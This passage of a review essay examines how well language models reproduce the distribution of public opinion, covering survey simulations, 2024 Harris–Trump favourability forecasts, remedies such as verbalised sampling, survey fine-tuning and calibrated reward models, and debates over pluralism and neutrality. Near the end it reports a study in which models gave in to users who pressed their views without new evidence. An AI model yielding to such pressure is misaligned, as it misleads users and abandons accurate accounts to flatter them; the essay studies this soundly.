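Jang and colleagues found the same weakness in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they tested on five targets each. The models' sampled answers missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of the 25 cases, while their descriptions were never off by more than 0.05. The size of the error varied by model. When asked for a 70/30 split, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer 77% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time.

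These tests provide little evidence about public opinion, because the prompt contained the percentages and the model only had to repeat them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failing to follow a stated distribution from failing to cover the range of valid answers. Survey questions are a better test of what a model has learned about people, because the model must supply the percentages itself.

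### Percentages for survey questions

Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from OpinionQA. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. When the researchers asked GPT-4o once per question, without personas, what percentage of the whole population would choose each answer, the distance fell to 0.22.

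The simulated people rarely changed their answers. The researchers asked each of five personas the same 20 questions 50 times. The answer never varied in 57 of the 100 combinations of persona and question, and in 80 the same answer came up more than 90% of the time. Each persona was defined by six facts, which don't determine a person's opinion that firmly. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question left the distance at 0.48, so unrepresentative personas did not cause the error.

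Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions were more accurate than its simulated answers, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49. This suggests that the advantage is not limited to questions where the model happens to know the result. On these 25 questions, the descriptions still put a third of the probability on the wrong answers.

Meister and colleagues had found a similar advantage in models from 2023 and 2024. They asked models to represent groups such as Democrats, Republicans or the people of one country on questions about politics, culture and books. The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' distributions and each group's real answers, for three ways of getting a distribution from a model.

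| Model | Letter probabilities | List of 30 answers | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Claude Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Giving every option an equal share would score 0.363, which is better than all three results for letter probabilities. The descriptions also beat this baseline, so their advantage does not come only from being more spread out.

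The lists may be closer to descriptions of a distribution than to samples from it. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten lists of 20 answers for each target, the answers came in nearly the same order every time, and for a fair coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails. It was apparently laying out the right proportions instead of making 20 separate choices. The earlier failure returned when they asked for a "list" of one answer.

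Meister and colleagues also recorded the probabilities of the answer letters and then applied a higher temperature to them. Because this changes only those probabilities, a researcher can use any temperature without making the model produce nonsense. The higher temperature cut GPT-4's distance from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama's only from 0.495 to 0.469. Researchers may therefore be able to recover some of the lost spread from a model's probabilities, but not reliably.

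On the questions about American opinion and books, GPT-4's descriptions were only modestly closer to the groups' actual answers than crowd workers' guesses were, with an average distance of 0.204 compared with 0.250. Meister and colleagues point out that people are poor judges of what the other party thinks, and that nobody would base a social survey on such guesses.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, focused on political issues. They took 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 US adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each group and question, GPT-4o-mini either answered 20 times as a member of the group or estimated the group's percentages. On average, the standard deviation was 0.42 too low in the simulated answers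 and 0.04 too high in the estimated percentages.

But when a group largely agreed, the descriptions exaggerated its disagreement, and the simulated answers were sometimes more accurate. This matters for questions about politicians because members of the same party often agree about them. In July 2021, for example, 92% of Democrats approved of Joe Biden, so a model that simulated every Democrat as approving would be off by only 8 points, and a description could easily be off by more.

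The descriptions also misplaced the average answer. Gong and colleagues give the typical error as 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this figure is doubtful because they report an average Wasserstein distance of only 0.090. On the same scale, the gap between two averages cannot be larger than the Wasserstein distance between their distributions. The errors were larger for conservatives than for liberals or moderates, and this comparison doesn't depend on the scale.

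GPT-4o-mini might also describe opinion well because it memorized published results. The 2022 survey came out in March 2023, and the model's training data run to October 2023. Gong and colleagues consider it unlikely that the model was trained on the results for these particular groups, but they can't rule it out. For a new politician, there would be no published results to memorize, and no one could check the model's estimate until someone took a poll.

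A model can predict the average human answer well and still understate how much people's answers vary. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested newer models on surveys, personality questions and economic games. Of the seven models whose spread it reports, Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human averages but kept the least human variation, with a dispersion retention of 0.53. Among the general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the most variation, at 0.70.

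### How far to trust a description

Liu and colleagues agree that descriptions match human opinion better than letter probabilities do, but question what the match means. On the World Values Survey, the alignment scores of three open models were 0.84 to 0.88 for descriptions and 0.77 to 0.80 for letter probabilities. Descriptions scored higher because they matched the spread of public answers better. The models' most likely answer was about equally close to the public's most common answer under both methods.

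The descriptions also showed somewhat more disagreement than there was. Their normalised entropy averaged 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.77 for people. This extra spread helped Mongolia rank misleadingly high, because answers there were spread almost evenly across the options.

The two methods had different leading answers on 37% of questions. On these questions, the answer the model would give for the group was not the one it described as most common, so it had not simply reduced the opinions it described to the majority view. This is a harder problem than lost spread, because adjusting the temperature never changes which answer is most likely and so cannot reconcile the two answers.

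Liu and colleagues call the descriptions the model's knowledge and the letter probabilities its behaviour, but one of their checks casts doubt on the first label. They tested whether six models matched people in 11 countries and regions more closely where the models scored higher on two tests of everyday cultural knowledge. If descriptions were the better guide to what a model knows, this relationship should be stronger for descriptions than for letter probabilities. It was stronger for letter probabilities in nine of the 12 comparisons. Eleven places are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to treat a description as a direct measure of the model's knowledge.

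The proposed solution is to blend the two distributions so that the leading answer usually matches the one the model would give. Across six models, blending raised the rate of matches from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the total variation distance from human opinion also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. The blend describes a model more accurately for someone who plans to use its answers, but it does not change those answers.

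### Forecasts for Harris and Trump

The best evidence on named politicians comes from the 2024 US presidential election. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. In some of these questions, they asked the models to forecast the election's exit polls, including the percentages of voters who would view a candidate favourably, view them unfavourably, or skip the question.

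*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* compared the forecasts for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump with five polls from Ipsos, ABC News/Ipsos, Quinnipiac, Gallup and CNN. It tested nine configurations, including some models both with and without web search, and all nine overstated Harris's favourability, by 10% to 40%. The median forecast was about 60% favourable, while the polls were nearly evenly divided. The forecasts from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were well above 80%.

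The errors for Trump were smaller and depended on the poll. The forecasts were typically 5 to 8 points below the Quinnipiac and Gallup figures but above the other three. The largest gap was with ABC News/Ipsos, at 10 to 15 points. The highest and lowest forecasts were only about 10 points apart. Much of the apparent error for Trump may therefore reflect differences between the polls.

The comparison is inexact because the models had to predict what voters would tell an exit poll in November, while three of the five polls covered all adults and the earliest took place in July. Opinion among people who voted could have differed from those polls by several points. That difference might explain part of the median error for Harris, but it could hardly explain a forecast above 80%.

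Web search did not consistently improve the forecasts. The study had to leave out models that refused or gave no usable percentages, so its results describe the models most likely to give an estimate. Claude 3 Haiku gave usable forecasts for Trump but not for Harris.

Individual replies also differed in ways that the averages do not show. On September 23, Claude 3.5 Sonnet forecast that 42% of voters would view Harris favourably and 51% unfavourably, an error in the opposite direction from the general pattern. Other models repeated the same figures for days, and GPT-4o's forecast for Trump never changed. A model's description of public opinion can be as rigid as the single answer it replaces, and its percentages do not show how uncertain the estimate is.

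The researchers suggest that the models had learned from a decade of coverage of Trump but had much less text about Harris as a presidential candidate. A model's own lean may also affect its estimate of what others think. In the same dataset, Cen and colleagues found that the models most often associated Trump with words such as "divisive" and "corrupt", and frequently linked Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". Neither study can separate these explanations, because skewed training text could produce both the associations and the forecasts.

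The forecasts did not fit together either. Cen and colleagues also asked for separate exit-poll forecasts for each candidate's voters. In a two-candidate race, the figure for all voters must be a weighted average of the figures for the two camps:

$$f_{\text{all}} = s\,f_{\text{Harris}} + (1-s)\,f_{\text{Trump}}$$

Here $f$ is the forecast percentage of voters who give a particular answer, and $s$ is Harris's share of the vote. Suppose a model predicts that 95% of Harris's voters, 5% of Trump's and 60% of all voters will view Harris favourably. These forecasts imply that Harris will win 61% of the vote. Cen and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to the models' forecasts and found that some exit-poll questions implied a Harris victory and others a Trump victory, so the models' percentages did not come from one consistent picture of the electorate.

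A model can describe about the right amount of disagreement and still misplace the centre of opinion. With two possible answers, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the favourable share. It is 0.50 for an evenly divided public and 0.49 for the median Harris forecast of 60%, so the forecast keeps almost all of the spread but shows a clear majority where opinion is nearly tied. At 80%, the standard deviation falls to 0.40, so the forecast would also understate the disagreement.

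The election dataset covers only models released before July 2024, so it excludes GPT-5 and Claude 4. Newer models may estimate opinion of Harris and Trump more accurately, but their training data probably includes reports of the 2024 polls, so a fair test would have to use polls taken after that data ended.

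## Can the spread be restored?

If a model can describe public disagreement but gives the same answer every time, the easiest remedy is to prompt it for the percentage of people who hold each view, then pick an answer at random in those proportions. Other remedies take more work because they involve retraining the model, changing what its training rewards, or starting again from the base model.

### Asking for several answers at once

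Zhang and colleagues propose verbalised sampling, a prompting method that needs no training. The user asks a model for several replies and a probability for each. A random-number generator can then choose among the replies, so the model doesn't have to.

On a survey question with fixed options, verbalised sampling is almost the same as asking for percentages. Jang and colleagues compared the two on their 100 Pew questions and found no significant difference in accuracy. Verbalised sampling should therefore have the same large advantage that asking for percentages has over pooling the answers of simulated people.

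When a question has many valid answers, the stated probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalised sampling with a plain request for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, the plain request covered 90% of the valid ones and verbalised sampling 84%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89% and 90%. Covering the valid answers is also easier than getting their proportions right, since a model that lists both approval and disapproval has full coverage even if it gets their shares wrong.

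Sampling answers from a model's description of public opinion reproduces any errors in that description. A model that forecast 60% favourable views of Kamala Harris when the polls were nearly even would give favourable answers 60% of the time. The spread can also be too wide, as it was when Ziaei tried this method with GPT-4o.

### Varying the prompt

Some simulations need a separate answer from each simulated person, which a single description can't provide. For these, Jang and colleagues vary the prompt from call to call. Each call uses one of four answer orders, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three ways of presenting the persona, for 36 combinations. The method needs no extra calls. It reduced the average total variation distance between GPT-4o's answers and Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36, or by 21%.

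Noise alone can lower this distance, so the researchers tested whether the varied prompts did more than add noise. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words added almost no variety and did not improve accuracy, so trivial changes to the prompts do not explain the improvement. Noise still might, because raising the temperature to 1.5 produced a similar improvement per unit of added entropy, as we would expect if any kind of variety were enough.

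The results by party are better evidence of real disagreement. Random noise should make simulated Democrats and Republicans harder to tell apart, but with varied prompts their answers differed significantly on 33 of 50 questions, up from 27. The simulated gap between the parties also ran in the same direction as the real one on 76% of questions, up from 64%. In two open models, the pooled answers moved closer to the distribution each model gave when asked to describe opinion, and ended up closer to that distribution than to an even spread.

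Jang and colleagues do not establish why this works. Changing the wording may reveal how firm an answer is. Suppose a model favours approval slightly for one persona and strongly for another. With fixed wording, it answers "approve" for both every time. If a new answer order nudges it towards disapproval, that might change only the first persona's answer. How often each persona's answer changes would then give some information about that persona's view.

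Varying the order of the answer options can also produce false disagreement. If a model always picks option A and a program reverses the options half the time, the model will appear evenly split on every politician. If the public is divided 55/45, the total variation distance will be only 0.05, even though the model's answers have nothing to do with the politician. Asking about a politician with 20% approval would expose the problem, because the distance would then be 0.30.

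### Training on survey answers

Training can improve a model's ability to vary its answers in set proportions. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of twelve models to produce outputs with the right frequencies, and compared them with the untrained model at many temperatures. For ten of the twelve, both trained versions came closer to the target distributions than the untrained model did, even when the untrained model used whichever temperature turned out best for each prompt. The model must still learn the right proportions for a given question, which survey answers can teach it.

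*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* applied supervised fine-tuning to four small instruction-tuned models, using data from the General Social Survey, the ANES survey of US voters and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the model learned to reproduce the answer of one respondent from that group. Many respondents shared a description but disagreed, so the same prompt appeared with different answers. The training loss was lowest when the model gave each answer a probability equal to its share of the responses to that prompt.

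The study measures spread by the chance that two independent answers to a question are the same. It divides this figure for the model by the figure for people:

$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

Here $q(a)$ is the model's probability of answer $a$, and $p(a)$ is the share of people who chose it. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as people's, and a higher ratio means they are too uniform. If people split 55/45, two people picked at random agree 50.5% of the time. If the model approves 99% of the time, two of its answers agree 98% of the time, so the ratio is 98/50.5, or 1.94.

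Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had ratios close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four models had ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller training sets could move the ratio further from 1, and one raised Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the General Social Survey from 0.99 to 2.22.

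The ratio doesn't show whether a model favours the same side as the public, because a 45/55 split scores the same as 55/45. The study therefore also measured the total variation distance between the models' opinions and the public's. The median distance fell from 0.32–0.76 before training to 0.06–0.11 after training on the full data, so the models had learned much of what people thought as well as how much they disagreed.

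One of the 44 ANES questions is about presidential approval, which is the closest any of these remedies has come to being tested on a politician. The study reports medians over many questions, so the result for this one is unknown. The prompts also give the decade but not the year, so a model could blend opinions of two presidents who served in the same decade.

The study held out some respondents but tested the models on questions they had trained on. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* tested new questions instead. It trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct directly on the percentages for 70% of the OpinionQA questions, using the loss

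$$L = -\sum_a p(a)\ln q(a)$$

which is smallest when the model's distribution equals the human one. For a 55/45 public, the loss is 0.69 for a model that matches it and 2.08 for a model at 99% approval.

The trained model's average Wasserstein distance from public opinion was 0.13 on unseen questions, while the untrained model's was 0.22 across the dataset. Choosing one temperature for all the questions, with no training, reduced the untrained model's distance to 0.17, so more than half of the improvement could have come from making the answers less concentrated. The rest probably reflects something the model learned about opinion, because temperature can't change which answer is most likely. Training on one topic also brought the model closer to public opinion on almost every other topic.

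The trained model did worse on a test of general knowledge. Its written replies showed no visible change. The study compared 100 replies from each version of the model on each of eight open questions, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare. Someone who asked this model about a politician in conversation might therefore get the same kind of reply as before, even if its multiple-choice answers had become much more varied.

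### Why survey training can also narrow the spread

Ziaei found that survey training reduced the spread of answers, while *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reported a wider spread. These results are compatible, and part of the difference comes from how spread was measured. If 55% of the people who fit a description approve of a politician, a perfectly trained model's answer probabilities will match that split, but its most likely answer, which Ziaei used in the main tests, will always be "approve".

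A low sampling temperature could explain the slight narrowing after supervised fine-tuning in Ziaei's study, since Ziaei did not rule this out by sampling that model at higher temperatures. It can't explain the narrowing after DPO, because raising the temperature to 1 barely changed the DPO models' answers.

For those models, the training method is a likely cause. When people are split 55/45, supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match that split, whereas DPO can amplify the majority's share.

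Ziaei also trained on 15 questions and tested on six others, so the models had to predict how divided people were on questions they had not been trained on. Because the personas were longer, fewer people shared a description. The same prompt therefore appeared less often with conflicting answers, which gave the models less direct evidence of disagreement.

### Combining models of different communities

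Modular pluralism, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses several models to represent different communities in a population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* describes how these community models pass their outputs to a larger model that combines them. The system weights each community by its size to match the population's proportions, for example the shares of Democrats and Republicans in the United States.

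The same paper objects that the method assumes each community model represents its group well, which is hard to test. As with simulated partisans, the national result can look right even when the community models are wrong. For example, a Democratic model that always approved of Joe Biden and a Republican model that never did would restore disagreement between the parties but not within them.

### Reward models that disagree

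The remaining methods change what preference training aims for. Halpern and colleagues replace the usual single reward model with a set of reward models, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For replies $y_1$ and $y_2$, the predicted share is

$$\hat{p}(y_1,y_2) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)]$$

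where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of reward model $r_j$, and the bracketed term is 1 if that model prefers $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The calibration error is the average squared difference between this prediction and the annotators' real split.

Suppose 55% of annotators prefer a reply that approves of a politician to one that disapproves. In a calibrated set of reward models, those that score the approving reply higher have a total weight of 0.55, and the rest score the disapproving reply higher. The developer trains a separate language model on each reward model and, for each request, picks one of the language models at random according to its weight. The system then approves 55% of the time, even if each language model only ever gives one answer. A single reward model that only ranks the two replies can at best match the majority, which gives a squared error of 0.45², or about 0.20.

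The number of reward models needed depends on the error a developer will accept, not on the number of annotators. Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of reward models proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to reach an average error of $\varepsilon$. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, unless P equals NP. In practice, they add one reward model at a time and train each on the error that remains. The resulting sets had lower calibration error than the best possible single ranking.

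The method doesn't require annotators' identities, but this means it can't recover which opinions the same person holds. Suppose two rival politicians each have 50% approval, and nobody approves of both. A set in which half the reward models favour both politicians and half favour neither would be perfectly calibrated, because each politician would get the right share of approval, even though nobody holds either combination of views.

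### Holding the mix of stances near a target

Pairwise calibration and preference matching both reproduce the preferences of annotators. The method that Dierking and colleagues propose, stance-distribution matching, lets the developer choose the target instead. It adds a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

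Here $p$ is the share of the model's replies that express each stance, and $q$ is the target. A smaller $\eta$ holds the model closer to the target. The new penalty depends only on how often each stance appears, so it does not affect how the model chooses among approving replies or among disapproving ones.

In the earlier example, ordinary RLHF with a $\beta$ of 25 raised approval from 55% to 99.5%. Suppose the same reward also made the model prefer a clear reply to a rambling one nine times out of ten, both among approving replies and among disapproving ones. The developer now requires an exact 55/45 split between approval and disapproval.

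| Reply | After ordinary RLHF | Multiplied by | With the 55/45 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves, clear | 89.55% | 0.553 | 49.5% |
| Approves, rambling | 9.95% | 0.553 | 5.5% |
| Disapproves, clear | 0.45% | 90 | 40.5% |
| Disapproves, rambling | 0.05% | 90 | 4.5% |

The probability of every approving reply is multiplied by 0.55/0.995, and that of every disapproving reply by 0.45/0.005. Clear replies are still nine times as common as rambling ones within each group, so the model keeps what it learned from the reward about writing well.

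If the target is a penalty rather than an exact requirement, the share of each stance $s$ ends up between the RLHF result and the target:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

In the example, approval would be about 84% with an $\eta$ of 10, 60% with an $\eta$ of 1 and 55.5% with an $\eta$ of 0.1. With $\eta$ fixed at 1, it would stay at about 60% however large $\beta$ became. But a large reward gap can outweigh the penalty. If 90% of annotators preferred approval, approval could reach about 92% with the same $\eta$ and target.

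The version Dierking and colleagues actually trained is looser than this. One judge model identifies the relevant prompts, and another rates the stance of each reply from 1 to 7. Estimating the mix for every prompt separately would take many replies, so they pool the ratings from all relevant prompts and compare the overall mix with the target. A model could meet a pooled 55/45 target and still be as one-sided about each politician as before, by always approving of 55 politicians and always disapproving of 45 others.

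The researchers tested the method in two preliminary runs on cultural values, with a reward for one value and a stance target for another. In the first run, the probability of taking the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the stance target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Substantial divergence remained, especially in the second run, where the reward partly conflicted with the target. The runs show that training can change the mix of stances, but they don't show that it can match the views of a real public, because the researchers chose the targets themselves instead of taking them from polls.

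### Keeping the variety of the base model

Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss of variety instead of repairing it. They label the documents used in base training with features such as topic, so that the model learns to write a label before the text. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns how to reply given a label, but the training does not directly teach it which labels to choose. The finished model first generates a label from the range it learned in base training, then writes a reply to match.

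In story writing, this method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter base model and its standard fine-tuned version. The researchers did not test political opinions. If the labels recorded a writer's stance on a politician, the method would tend to preserve the mix of stances in the training text, which may differ greatly from the mix in a poll. It is also the hardest remedy to apply to an existing model, because it changes the base training.

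### What each remedy needs

To restore the spread, someone has to choose whose views a model should reflect, find out what those people think, and decide which questions are contested. The remedies differ in what data they need and who makes these choices.

| Remedy | Whose spread it aims for | Data needed | Who decides what is contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised sampling | The population named in the prompt | A current poll, to check the result | The person who writes the prompt |
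| Varied prompts | The people described in the personas | Details of those people, and a poll to check the result | The person who runs the simulation |
| Survey fine-tuning | The survey's respondents | Thousands of answers or published percentages | Whoever selects the survey questions |
| Modular pluralism | The communities that have a model | Text or answers from each community, and its size | The system's designer |
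| Pairwise calibrated rewards | The annotators | Several annotators' choices for each pair of replies | Nobody, since any disagreement counts |
| Stance-distribution matching | Any population the developer chooses | A target share for each stance | The developer and a judge model |
| Labels in base training | The writers of the training text | Labelled documents | Whoever designs the labels |

Counting any disagreement is risky because annotators also disagree about facts. If 10% of them preferred a false claim about a politician's voting record, perfectly calibrated rewards would give that claim 10% of the weight. The other methods can exclude factual questions, but only if someone identifies them first.

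Polls also go out of date. By September 2021, a model trained to match the July poll on Biden would have been wrong about which view of him was more common. Correcting the model would take more training, whereas a prompt could include the new figures.

A developer with a current poll on a politician could have a program draw short answers directly from the poll, without relying on the model's knowledge. Training is more useful for questions that nobody has polled, but then the developer cannot check whether the restored spread matches the public's actual views.

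## Should a model reflect the spread of views on politicians?

A model that answered questions about a politician in the same proportions as the public would help a pollster, but not a voter who asks only once. Whether a model should reflect the spread of opinion therefore depends on what the person asking needs. Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to represent disagreement, and reticence is a fourth option:

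- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.
- Overton pluralism: the model sets out all the reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism: the model adopts a particular view when someone asks it to.
- Reticence: the model gives no verdict of its own. It can still provide facts and describe other people's views, so it is not refusing to discuss the politician.

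A model can meet several of these standards. For example, it could describe both sides without giving a verdict, then argue for one side on request.

### Answering in the public's proportions

The case for distributional pluralism is strongest when a model stands in for a population. A pollster who tests a draft question about a politician on a model needs to know whether the question divides people, and a model that approves of the politician every time would not show this.

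Another argument for reflecting the spread of views is that one chatbot can give the same verdict to millions of people. Suppose a million undecided voters ask about a politician, and the verdict changes the vote of one in a hundred. A model that always approves would move 10,000 votes towards the politician. A model that approves 55% of the time would move 5,500 votes towards and 4,500 away, for a net gain of 1,000.

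This is a good argument against repeating a single verdict, but a weaker one for matching the public, because the proportional model still adds votes to the side that is already ahead. A model that split its verdicts evenly would have no net effect, whatever the public thought, and a model that gave no verdict would not move votes in this way at all.

An individual voter also gains nothing from a randomly chosen answer. Two neighbours could ask the same question about a politician and get opposite answers, without knowing that the difference was due to chance. Any reasons the model gave would support whichever answer it happened to pick. Telling both neighbours that, say, 55% of the public approves of the politician would be more informative.

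The public also holds prejudices. Sorensen and colleagues note that a proportional model will often repeat common opinions even if they are harmful, and suggest allowing only reasonable answers, but removing answers changes the proportions. If 10 of the 45 percentage points of disapproval come from people who object to a politician's religion, removing their answers raises approval from 55% to 61%. The model then no longer matches the public, because its developer has chosen which people's disapproval to include.

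Someone must also choose which population the model should match. In July 2021, a model matching Democrats would have approved of Joe Biden nearly every time, and one matching Republicans only rarely. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose views a general model like ChatGPT should match, since people in many countries use it. They also note that many open-ended questions have no polling data.

Santurkar and colleagues warned against using their alignment score, the best-known measure of this kind, as a target. A developer who maximised the score would train a model to share a particular group's opinions, including its prejudices.

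### Setting out the range of views

An Overton answer lets an individual user weigh the main arguments for and against a politician, which a one-word verdict does not.

The hard part is deciding which arguments to include. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. By the second criterion, a popular belief could qualify even when the evidence is against it. They allow developers to add restrictions, such as safety rules, but someone still has to decide what to leave out.

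Tuning may already push models towards this kind of answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with its tuned chat version on 434 questions about controversial topics. The researchers collected five replies per question from each model and had GPT-4 classify each reply as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

Most of the base model's replies took one side. The chat model gave many more "both" replies, and its stance varied less from one reply to the next. Its replies were also longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37. The chat model was less pluralistic by the distributional standard, but a single reply covered more views, which measuring entropy alone would have missed.

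Lake and colleagues also checked whether tuning had removed useful information. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, they found that when a base model's reply contained something missing from the chat model's, the base model's reply was usually unhelpful. However, they used GPT-4 to judge helpfulness, and because it is also a tuned model, it may be biased towards the style of other tuned models.

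This result qualifies the idea that tuning reduces a model to one opinion, but it doesn't contradict the Biden result, which came from a forced choice. The study used a small model from 2023 and did not focus on politicians.

An answer that seems to cover many views may only repeat a few of them. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) used arguments about 100 controversial topics to test whether models could count the distinct opinions in a paragraph. The models tended to overestimate the number. A developer who uses a model to check coverage could therefore credit an answer with five viewpoints when it contains only two.

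### Leaders with documented abuses

Two-sided answers aren't always better. One question Lake and colleagues used was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. Answering "both" would be false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one.

False balance is most serious for political leaders responsible for well-documented abuses. A reply that gives equal space to a leader's road-building and mass killings may include both supporters' and critics' views and still mislead the reader about the leader's record. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but note that current models struggle to do this.

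A leader may also be popular at home despite strong evidence of abuses. Polls in a dictatorship may overstate approval because people are afraid to criticise the government, and a model that matched those polls would overstate it too.

Separating facts from value judgements helps decide when a model should reflect the spread of views. If the evidence is clear, a model should say plainly whether a leader's forces shot protesters. It can describe the disagreement over whether the leader's economic policies did more good than harm, because the answer depends partly on values. This distinction does not settle every case. For example, most people would expect a direct answer on whether mass killing was wrong, although that is a moral judgement.

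The same problem affects attempts to define neutrality by what each side will accept. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval". This means that as many people as possible on each side should say an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. An answer that 65% of supporters and 65% of critics consider fair would be more neutral than one that 80% of supporters and 60% of critics consider fair.

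For an ordinary dispute between parties, a practical test is to survey both sides and compare how many people on each side accept the model's account. But if a leader has a record of abuses, 90% of critics and only 30% of supporters might accept an accurate account. A vaguer account could narrow that gap, but it would be a worse account.

A single dominant answer may therefore be justified for some leaders. For example, all eight models in the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave Min Aung Hlaing low ratings, which is evidence of a fault only if the facts about him are in real dispute. But models don't reliably treat autocrats more harshly. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in another study.

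### Agreeing with each user

Steerable pluralism lets users choose which perspective they want, so developers don't have to choose one population's views for everybody. It is useful to a student preparing for a debate or a campaign worker anticipating criticism. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* recommends letting users pick from a menu of ideological perspectives rather than having the model infer their choice.

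One objection is that developers must still decide which perspectives to allow. Another is that a model asked for a broad perspective such as "conservative" may give a stereotype, as the studies of simulated partisans found. People might also choose only the perspective they already hold, though they would at least know they had chosen it, unlike when a model adapts to them without being asked.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that such adaptation exposes a gap in the usual definitions of pluralism. Suppose 55% of users approve of a politician, 45% disapprove, and a model agrees with each of them. Its answers match the public's 55/45 split, so their total variation distance from public opinion is zero, but no user encounters disagreement. If the model instead drew its answers at random in the same proportions, about 49.5%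 of users would get a verdict that differed from their own.

A standard poll question would not detect this, because it gives the model no hint of the user's opinion. Researchers would need to ask the question again after a user has expressed support or criticism, and compare the answers.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested something close to this with 198 two-turn conversations on subjects including health, finance and civic life. The user first made a claim involving values, then insisted on a stronger version without giving new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's position in 73% of the conversations. Human coders judged that it had a principled reason for 18% of its revisions, had simply given in for 49%, and fell somewhere in between for the rest. GPT-4o was tested on 100 of the conversations and moved towards the user in 81% of them.

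The researchers describe the test as a small illustration. Its design makes it hard for a model to change its answer on principle, because the user offered no new argument and the model had to supply one itself. In a third of the conversations, the user's original claim was broadly correct, so some movement towards it may have been reasonable. Because the test applied deliberate pressure, the percentages do not measure how often models give in during ordinary conversations. The shift towards users' own parties in the Princeton field audit was only slight.

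The objection also applies to Overton and reticent models. A model may begin with a balanced account of a politician and abandon it when the user complains. Researchers therefore have to test a model over several turns to judge whether it preserves disagreement.

### Giving no verdict

The case for models withholding opinions on politicians is that a chatbot used by much of the electorate could give its developer unusual influence over an election, whereas a newspaper columnist who endorses a candidate is one voice among many. A model that gives no verdict can still help people find a voting record or understand a policy.

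A model that withholds its opinions can still be biased, since it may choose unflattering facts about one politician and flattering facts about another. Withholding opinions can also become a way to avoid uncomfortable questions. OpenAI (2025) says in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

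### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec combines reticence with Overton pluralism. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally give relevant context and varying perspectives without taking a stance. When a topic has several perspectives, OpenAI wants the model to present the strongest arguments for each and to give each perspective attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. The Spec does not explain what the model should do when a view is popular but poorly supported.

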